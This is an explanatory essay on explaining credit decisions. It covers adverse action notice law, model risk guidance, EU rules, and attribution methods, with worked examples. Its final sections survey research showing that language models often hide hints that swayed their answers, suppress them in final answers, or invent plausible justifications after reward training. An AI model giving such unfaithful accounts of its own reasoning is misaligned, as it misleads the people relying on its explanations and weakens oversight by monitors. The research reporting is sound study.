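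The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

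A lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In its notice to the declined applicant, the made-up lender could list the share of the credit limit in use, missed payments and recent address changes. It would not have to explain that the missed payments counted so heavily only because the applicant was also close to the credit limit.

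Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. The lender can use the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The earlier scorecard gives 40 points for low credit use and 10 for heavy use, plus 50 points for a clean payment record and 5 for a blemished one. Suppose the pass mark is 60. An applicant with heavy use and a blemished record scores 15. Everyone who just passes has heavy use and a clean record (10 + 50). Compared with them, the applicant loses no points on credit use and 45 on payments, so the payment record is the only reason for the rejection.

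Now suppose that 60 per cent of all applicants have low use and 80 per cent have clean records. The averages are then 28 and 41, the shortfalls are 18 and 36, and the notice could give both reasons. Even for a fully transparent model, the regulation does not determine a single correct list, because the reasons depend on the comparison, just as an ablation's result depends on the reference value.

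Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. In the lender's network, credit use and missed payments have no separate scores because both act through h1. The lender has to decide whether the "factor" is each input variable or the combination. The commentary does not address this, and its examples are all single, familiar items.

When a network and a loan officer both take part in a credit decision, the reasons for declining an applicant must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the network declines the applicant, the reasons must relate to what it scored. If the applicant passes the network but the officer declines them, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed, even if the network scored the same items. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then declines the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages.

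The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a firm that uses a credit score from a consumer report in an adverse decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Under the statute's definition, these factors are listed in order of their effect on the score, as a CFPB circular noted (Federal Register, 2024). The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers that use consumer reports, whereas ECOA's notice rules cover only creditors. Disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not by itself meet a lender's duty under ECOA, because those factors may not be the lender's own reasons for declining credit.

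### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to issue circulars that set out how it read the law. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the CFPB stated that a lender could not justify breaking the notice rules by saying that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

Circular 2023-03 concerned lenders that choose the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, the CFPB said, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason to give, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of its link to future earnings. Likewise, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. The CFPB cited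 a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines because customers used places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

In the profession example, a network might well combine profession with other inputs into a latent feature that resembles earning potential. An analyst who found this feature might want to put "earning potential" on the notice, since it is what the network computed and sounds like a sensible reason. Under the CFPB's reading, the lender would probably have to name the profession instead.

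The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists them among dozens of others. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on non-binding documents justified keeping them. It did not point to an error in either circular, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

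The legal effect is limited because the circulars never imposed requirements of their own. Much of Circular 2023-03 repeated rules from Regulation B and its commentary. Under those rules, a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on the form. It also may not write "insufficient credit references" if it considers only references from banks. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page describes an April 2026 amendment to Regulation B that removed liability for policies with unequal effects on different groups, but the page mentions no change to the rules on stating reasons.

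Lenders no longer have the CFPB's account of how these rules apply to algorithms. A lender could now dispute the profession and shopping examples. It would find it harder to argue that not understanding its own model excuses it from giving accurate reasons, since the commentary makes no exception for such models.

Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. The CFPB announced in the same notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, but state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and bank supervisors can also enforce parts of consumer financial law. Some parts also allow private lawsuits. States can add duties of their own. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

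### Evidence for bank supervisors

Unlike applicants, bank supervisors want to know whether a bank's models work and whether the bank understands where they might fail. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

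The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

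The part most relevant to latent features concerns "conceptual soundness", roughly, whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. A bank checks this by examining and documenting the design, the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' tests. A reviewer can evaluate the underlying theory of some models, but the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

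In the lender's network, a reviewer could evaluate the theory unit by unit. h1 makes sense because missed payments are plausibly a worse sign in someone close to their limit. The reviewer might ask for evidence that recent moves predict default, which is the assumption behind h2, and ask why the developers kept h3, which does nothing. Reviewing each unit is not feasible for a network with thousands of them, so the bank would need one of the alternatives.

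Interpretability measures could include the probes and ablations described earlier, which examine latent features directly, whereas a benchmark only compares the network's outputs with those of another model, such as a scorecard. If the two models agree about 97 per cent of applicants, that is evidence that the network is not wildly wrong, but a latent feature may have pushed the other 3 per cent over the cut-off. Even where the models agree, they may rely on different features. Since the agencies offer benchmarking as an alternative, a bank can follow the guidance without identifying any latent features.

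The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. This gives a bank a practical reason to study latent features, because a reviewer who sees only a network's inputs and outputs can question its accuracy but has little basis for questioning how it reaches its results.

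Many banks buy their models. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. A bank in this position can usually change the inputs and observe the outputs, but it can't ablate a hidden unit unless the vendor gives it access to the model's internals or runs the test itself.

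### Generative and agentic models

The April 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, such as language models that write text, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. They leave each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management, and they announced that they plan to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI.

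In November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government adopted the term "super intelligence" in an executive order that autumn for what it had previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary systems. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic models that the April guidance leaves out, and it covers credit decisions among other uses.

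In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under this approach, a language model that decides on loans would deserve close attention because its decisions affect applicants. The framework's sixteen components include testing, documentation and additions to model risk management. But the framework does not set expectations that banks must meet, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

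Neither document therefore requires a bank to show what happens inside a language model, where latent features are hardest to identify. But the rules on adverse action notices do cover these models, so an applicant rejected by a language model has the same right to accurate reasons as one rejected by a scorecard. If the bank uses the language model to write the reasons, even a fluent explanation meets this duty only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed.

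### Europe and Canada

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect them. Under Article 15(1)(h), this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision, if a lender draws strongly on the score.

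The Court explained what "logic" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. A firm might instead explain how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

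The made-up lender could do this without mentioning a hidden unit. Each of the following changes, by itself, would have brought the declined applicant's risk of 0.50 below the cut-off of 0.40:

- Credit use below 0.7, instead of 0.9
- Missed payments below 0.4, instead of 0.6
- Address changes below about 0.37, instead of 0.7

The lender can find these figures by running the network repeatedly. They are accurate and useful to the applicant, but they describe only cases similar to the applicant's. A court might want more evidence of the "principles actually applied", for example that missed payments have no effect on people who use little of their credit.

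The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which vendors often cite as a reason not to disclose how a model works. A firm that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A firm may therefore have to show a judge far more about its model than it shows the applicant.

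The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. It divides the duties among three audiences:

- Under Article 13, the company that develops a system must make it transparent enough for the firms that use it to interpret its output.
- Under Article 86, a person whom a decision significantly affects can ask the firm that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
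- Under Annex IV, the developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of its different parameters.

Annex IV comes closest to requiring a developer to explain a model's internal workings, because it requires an explanation of the relevance of the model's "parameters". In machine learning, a parameter is usually a weight, and on that reading a developer would have to explain millions of weights, which would be impossible one by one. Summarizing the latent features that the weights produce would be a sensible way to comply, but a developer could also read "parameters" as the input variables. Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13 and Annex IV, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. Article 86 does not cover a diagnostic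 model that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods. Like the US guidance, it concerns what an institution does to satisfy itself and its supervisor, and gives customers no right to an explanation.

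### From true reasons to latent features

Someone might conclude from these duties that firms are already obliged to know their models' latent features. The argument would go like this:

1. A firm must give true reasons for its decisions.
2. The model's reasons run through its latent features.
3. Summaries by input variable can misstate those reasons.
4. Therefore, the firm must know its model's latent features.

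US lenders must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they used. The GDPR also requires true reasons for automated decisions, given the Court's emphasis on the principles "actually applied". The US guidance on model risk has no such requirement, because it concerns the quality of models rather than the reasons for individual decisions.

The claim that the model's reasons run through its latent features is harder to assess. It correctly describes the calculation, because an input to the lender's network can affect the risk estimate only through a hidden unit, but this doesn't show that the latent feature is the reason.

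Suppose an engineer replaces h1 with three other units. Two of them pass on u (credit use) and d (missed payments) unchanged. The third is k = max(0, 1 − u − d), which is active only when credit use and missed payments are low enough to add up to less than 1. The new formula is:

Risk = −0.4 + 0.5u + 0.5d + 0.5k + 0.3 h2

This gives every possible applicant the same risk as before. When u + d is above 1, k is zero and the first three terms equal 0.1 + 0.5(u + d − 1), as they did with h1. When u + d is below 1, k cancels the effect of u and d and leaves 0.1. For the declined applicant, the risk is −0.4 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.50.

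But the latent features are quite different. In the original network, removing h1 would have reversed the decision. The new network has no unit that detects heavy credit use together with missed payments. Its unit for detecting the absence of trouble is inactive for this applicant, so removing it would change nothing.

The lender presumably owes the applicant the same reasons whichever of these networks it installed, because both make the same decision about every applicant and would respond identically to any change in anyone's data. The true reason therefore seems to be how the decision depends on the applicant's circumstances, namely that missed payments count heavily against people who are close to their limit. An analyst can discover this by studying latent features, but it is not a fact about any particular hidden unit. The CFPB's example of the applicant's profession supports this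 view, since the CFPB wanted the lender to name the circumstance and not an intermediate quantity such as projected income.

The original network supports the claim that summaries by input can misstate the reasons. In that network, h1 added 0.25 to the applicant's risk and h2 added 0.15, so the combination of credit use and missed payments mattered most. Shapley values, with zero as the reference value for each input, divide the same total among the inputs. Credit use and missed payments get 0.125 each, an equal split of the 0.25, because neither would have had any effect without the other. Address changes get the full 0.15 and rank first.

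This makes no difference for an ECOA notice that lists all three inputs. It would matter under a rule like the FCRA's, where the order has to reflect importance. It would also matter if the lender gave only one reason, because the applicant would learn about their address changes and nothing about their credit.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a larger model has a latent feature that adds 0.20 to an applicant's risk and draws equally on twenty categories of spending. Three ordinary inputs add 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. An attribution gives each spending category 0.01, so a notice with the top four inputs lists the three ordinary ones and one spending category. Those four account for only 0.10 of the 0.29 that the model added, and the applicant could hardly tell from the notice that spending was the main reason.

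A careful lender could avoid this by treating all the spending categories as one group. That is easy when the inputs obviously belong together, but much harder when a latent feature combines, say, the hour of the application, the type of phone and the number of recent moves. A lender would be unlikely to think of grouping these inputs without first discovering that the model does so. This is probably the best practical reason to examine the model's internal workings.

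Even so, the conclusion is too strong. The commentary does not prescribe a method for choosing reasons, and a lender with few inputs can learn how they interact by changing them separately and together. A lender could also avoid the problem by using a scorecard. It is more defensible to conclude that a firm must know enough about how its model combines inputs to be confident that the reasons it gives are the principal ones. If the firm can't establish this by testing inputs and outputs, it has to examine the model's internal workings or use a different model.

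### Reasons that an applicant can understand

The CFPB wrote in Circular 2023-03 that notices help to prevent and reveal discrimination, and teach applicants what they could improve or which errors they should correct. A critic could object that a list of active hidden units would serve neither purpose for an ordinary applicant. The Court of Justice took a similar view when it held that a complex formula is not a meaningful explanation.

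This is a good reply to the view that firms must disclose latent features to applicants, but a firm may need to know more than it discloses. Suppose the made-up lender sends the declined applicant a notice that lists only credit use and missed payments, because people readily accept these reasons. The notice is easy to understand and everything in it is correct, but it omits the effect of recent moves. Without that effect, the risk would have been 0.35 and the lender would have approved the loan. Unless the lender had tested the model, it would not know that it had left out a factor necessary for the decision.

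The rule about the age of the car also puts accuracy ahead of plausibility, because the lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see its relevance. The lender may simplify its description of a factor, but it may not replace the factor with a more convincing one.

In *Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues warn that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could still allow complex models that banks can't fully explain, provided that the models perform better and the banks have adequate safeguards. This may be reasonable for a model that estimates a bank's total losses, since the bank can compare the estimates with its actual losses. It would not help a lender with its adverse action notices, because the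 law requires the reasons in them to be accurate, however well the model predicts.

### Which duties the argument reaches

The duties differ in how much a firm needs to know about its model's latent features.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What the firm owes | Does it need to know its latent features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Declined applicant | Specific, accurate principal reasons | Only if it can't establish the reasons by testing inputs |
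| FCRA | Person with the credit score | Key factors, in order of effect | As above, and more often, because the order matters |
| US guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) | Bank's own reviewers and examiners | Evidence that the design is sound; not enforceable | No, though studying them is one accepted approach |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected; a court or authority if there is a dispute over trade secrets | Procedure and principles actually applied | Sometimes, especially if a court examines the explanation |
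| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | System's role and main elements of the decision | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | Firms that use the system; authorities | Means of interpreting the output; general logic and relevance of parameters | Possibly, depending on how authorities interpret "parameters" |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Institution's own reviewers and supervisor | Sound management of model risk | Depends on the model and its risk |

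The argument is strongest for a lender with a large network, many overlapping inputs and a duty to give only a few reasons. It is weakest for the made-up lender, which can list all three inputs and check every interaction by hand.

Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but neither the regulation nor its commentary sets a test for how closely those reasons must match a network's calculation. Two lenders could therefore apply different attribution methods to the same model and applicant, send notices that name different factors, and each defend its notice as accurate.

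## Explanations that never open the model

Most firms explain a model's decisions without looking at its hidden units. For a scoring model, an analyst changes the inputs, records how the output changes and assigns each input variable a share of the result. This is called attribution. For a language model, a firm can ask the model to explain its decision or read the reasoning it writes before its answer.

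Attribution of this kind cannot show that a model relies on a particular latent feature. A method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same explanation for the lender's network and for the version without h1, because both give every applicant the same risk. The method might still show how the decision depends on the applicant's circumstances.

### Shapley values

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. The players here are the input variables, and the earnings are the difference between the applicant's risk and that of a reference applicant. The share of input i is

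φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The formula is equivalent to switching the inputs one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging each input's change over every possible order.

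The declined applicant has u = 0.9 (credit use), d = 0.6 (missed payments) and m = 0.7 (address changes), with a risk of 0.50. If the reference is zero for every input, its risk is 0.10, so the difference to divide among the inputs is 0.40.

| Order of switching | Added by u | Added by d | Added by m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, d, m | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| u, m, d | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| m, u, d | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
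| d, u, m | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| d, m, u | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| m, d, u | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

Address changes rank first, although h1 adds more to the risk, because averaging over the orders splits the 0.25 from h1 in half.

Models that behave differently can produce the same split. A model in which credit use and missed payments each added 0.125 separately would give this applicant the same Shapley values. But a clean payment record would lower the applicant's risk by 0.125 in that model and by 0.25 in the lender's network.

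An analyst can find the combination from outside the model by resetting inputs in pairs. Setting either u or d to zero lowers the risk by 0.25, and setting both to zero lowers it no further, so the two must act together. This is easy with three inputs, but with 500 there are 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples.

### The choice of reference

Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has u = 0.6, d = 0.2 and m = 0.2. This person's risk is also 0.10. Switching u now adds 0.05 if it is done first and 0.15 if it is done after d, for an average of 0.10. Switching d adds 0.10 if it is done first and 0.20 if it is done after u, for an average of 0.15. Address changes still get 0.15. Missed payments have risen from joint last to joint first, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

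*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem at the bank Capital One, using a small neural network trained on home equity credit applications. It reports that changing the reference could alter an explanation as much as changing the applicant's profile. Analysts commonly use an all-black picture as the reference for images, but lending has no obvious equivalent. The network rated both the average applicant and an applicant with no credit history as high risk, so neither was a neutral starting point. Explanations varied less when the references were applicants on the border between approval and refusal, and less still when they were the ten borderline applicants most similar to the person being assessed.

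SHAP software usually averages over many past applicants, which is also a choice of reference. FinRegLab warns that this choice can matter as much as the choice of method. The commentary on adverse action notices leaves US lenders some freedom to choose the reference.

### LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one applicant. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. For the declined applicant, they are 0.5 for u, 0.5 for d and 0.3 for m, if the copies are close enough to the original that h1 and h2 stay active.

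Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the reference to the applicant. An input's share is the distance it moves multiplied by the average slope of the output along the line:

share of i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

Here x is the applicant, r is the reference, f is the model and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. With the all-zero reference, h1 becomes active two thirds of the way along. The slope for credit use is therefore 0 for the first two thirds of the line and 0.5 for the rest, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.15.

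| Method | Credit use | Missed payments | Address changes | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, all-zero reference | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.15 | Address changes |
| Shapley, second reference | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Missed payments and address changes |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Credit use and address changes |
| LIME, close copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Credit use and missed payments |

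All four rows are correct calculations about the same decision. The first three divide up the 0.40, while LIME gives the rise in risk for each unit of an input.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as lowering missed payments below 0.4. It needs no reference applicant, but the analyst has to decide which changes count as small and which are possible. An applicant can pay down a balance but can't undo a recent move.

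### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

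Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which had 20 inputs compared with seven for the defendant data, and stronger again for text. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

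Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because a slope and a share of the total measure different things, as the lender's example shows. The disagreement becomes a problem when a firm treats both as "the reasons" and picks one after seeing the results.

Even a small difference between two methods' explanations can matter. In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) compared LIME with a slope-based method on a network that predicted credit card defaults from 23 inputs. The two methods shared four of their top five inputs, but only LIME's list included age, and US law restricts the use of age in lending. A lender that used only the slope-based method might not have investigated how its model used age.

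Agreement between explanations does not prove that they are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control when training a model. Earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues showed that a firm can also manipulate explanations of this kind to make a biased model look fair.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

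The theorem concerns how a model's output changes when one input changes near a particular case, for example whether the predicted risk rises or falls. It holds for any class of models flexible enough to include simple bent lines, as neural networks usually are. For any two candidate behaviours, the class contains two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution therefore can't tell the two behaviours apart, and it can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

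For example, suppose three models each have credit use, u, as their only input. The reference is u = 0, the applicant has u = 0.9, and all three models give a risk of 0.3 at both points. Between those points, the risk stays constant in the first model. In the second it falls to 0.1 at u = 0.5 and then rises again, and in the third it rises to 0.5 and then falls. Credit use therefore gets a share of zero in all three. But if the applicant used slightly less credit, the risk would stay the same in the first model, fall in the second and rise in the third.

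Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to an input at all, and which direction of change in the input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular datasets, but not on images.

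This is a serious problem for a lender that uses SHAP to advise applicants on what to change. It is less serious for a lender that only lists reasons, because a notice may compare the applicant with other people, and Shapley values measure that kind of comparison. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the answer from outside the model, by making the change and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten of its inputs, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model's output changes no faster than its inputs. For a small credit model, that many runs would take little computing time.

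### Tests on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant test for lenders. They trained several models on US credit bureau data, from a simple logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Technology companies then listed the four main drivers of the decision for each of 3,000 rejected credit card applicants, and the researchers did the same using free software.

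No one knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the rejection, the model should reject the match too. In the second, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the model would approve the applicant. The results for the complex models were as follows.

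| How the tool chose the four inputs | Matching applicants accepted (lower is better) | Rejected applicants approved after the change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

SHAP found inputs that were clearly related to the rejections, while LIME barely beat random choice. Ignoring the sign of SHAP values, a seemingly minor setting, also made a large difference. Tools that did this ranked inputs by the size of the value alone, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for rejection. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24 per cent of the matches.

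The good result for SHAP does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which allows attributions to work on particular models. The success was also limited, because improving the four inputs left 87 per cent of the applicants rejected. This was partly because some were far above the cut-off, but Blattner and colleagues also point out that complex models give each input a small weight and that related inputs tend to move together. Someone who matches the applicant on four inputs probably resembles them on many related ones, but the second test changes only those four. The same pattern would appear if the model combined many related inputs into one latent feature, although this experiment can't confirm that it did.

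Even with the better SHAP tools, only 1.8 of the four inputs named for a given applicant matched on average. Grouping similar inputs, such as different measures of late payment, raised that average by a little under one. A lender that groups its inputs before choosing reasons is therefore likely to produce more stable notices.

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for counterfactuals, meaning changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, the suggested changes often failed unless they were very numerous or unrealistically large, so a counterfactual can be accurate about the model but useless to the applicant.

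### The case for explaining from outside

Many of these methods work on any model, including one whose vendor won't disclose its hidden units, and some are very fast. Horel and colleagues ranked the inputs of their network across 25,000 cases in half a second, though LIME took six hours.

Explanations that never open the model may also be all that a notice requires. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's post on the Debevoise Data Blog, argues that a rejected mortgage applicant is entitled to be told the most important factors, not how the model weighed everything. It adds that a human loan officer couldn't fully explain a decision either.

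This is a fair reading of the duty to give principal reasons, but the comparison with a loan officer is weaker. A firm can change one fact and rerun a model as often as it likes, which it can't do with a loan officer's decision. It is reasonable to expect the firm to run such checks, especially when it must choose four reasons from hundreds of inputs.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

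The Debevoise lawyers, who otherwise defend the use of language models, warn that a model's answer about why it gave an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Firms may be tempted to copy that answer into a notice because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of any decision.

Reasoning models offer a more promising explanation because they write out their step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this working is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

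Anthropic researchers ran the best-known version in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which still mention such hints significantly more often than other models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

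Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its result in the Anthropic test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The tests also used exam questions, so the rates may differ for credit decisions.

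Another of Young's findings matters more to a lender. How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A note in an applicant's file about an earlier refusal might similarly affect a model's decision without being acknowledged.

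Second, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out much of the working anyway. Either way, a lender that keeps only the final answer would lose most of the evidence.

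Later experiments help to show when a chain of thought is informative. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints, which state the answer, with complex hints, from which the model has to work it out. Across eleven models, the chain of thought remained a useful guide when using the hint required calculation, because the model tended to write the calculation down. This is reassuring about long chains of reasoning, but less so about a lending model that associates a postcode with risk in a single step, since it would not need to write anything down.

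Training can make the problem worse or better. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic with hints that were right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it increasingly followed even the wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention the hints much more often. *CRoS* (2026) describes a similar improvement from a new training reward. In one of its examples, all seven models abandoned a correct answer for the hinted one, and those trained without the new reward tended to make up a plausible justification.

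Even when a model mentions a hint, it may not be describing how it reached its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. On a measure of textual similarity, the chains of thought for opposite answers were 96 per cent as similar as those for matching answers. Much of the reasoning therefore seems not to have determined the answer, although such a measure could miss a single decisive word.

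Success at spotting influenced answers can also mislead. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model read the reasoning and correctly classified all 22 test cases as influenced by a hint or not. But the influenced cases all had the hinted answer and the others had the correct one, so a rule that checked only the answer would have done just as well.

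A firm can test an explanation against the model's behaviour instead of relying on the model's own account. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated system that does this by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The investigating model produced the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars.

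Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside the model helped. They gave another model three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it to predict which edits would change a behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools could not change activations, so the test excluded ablation and patching.

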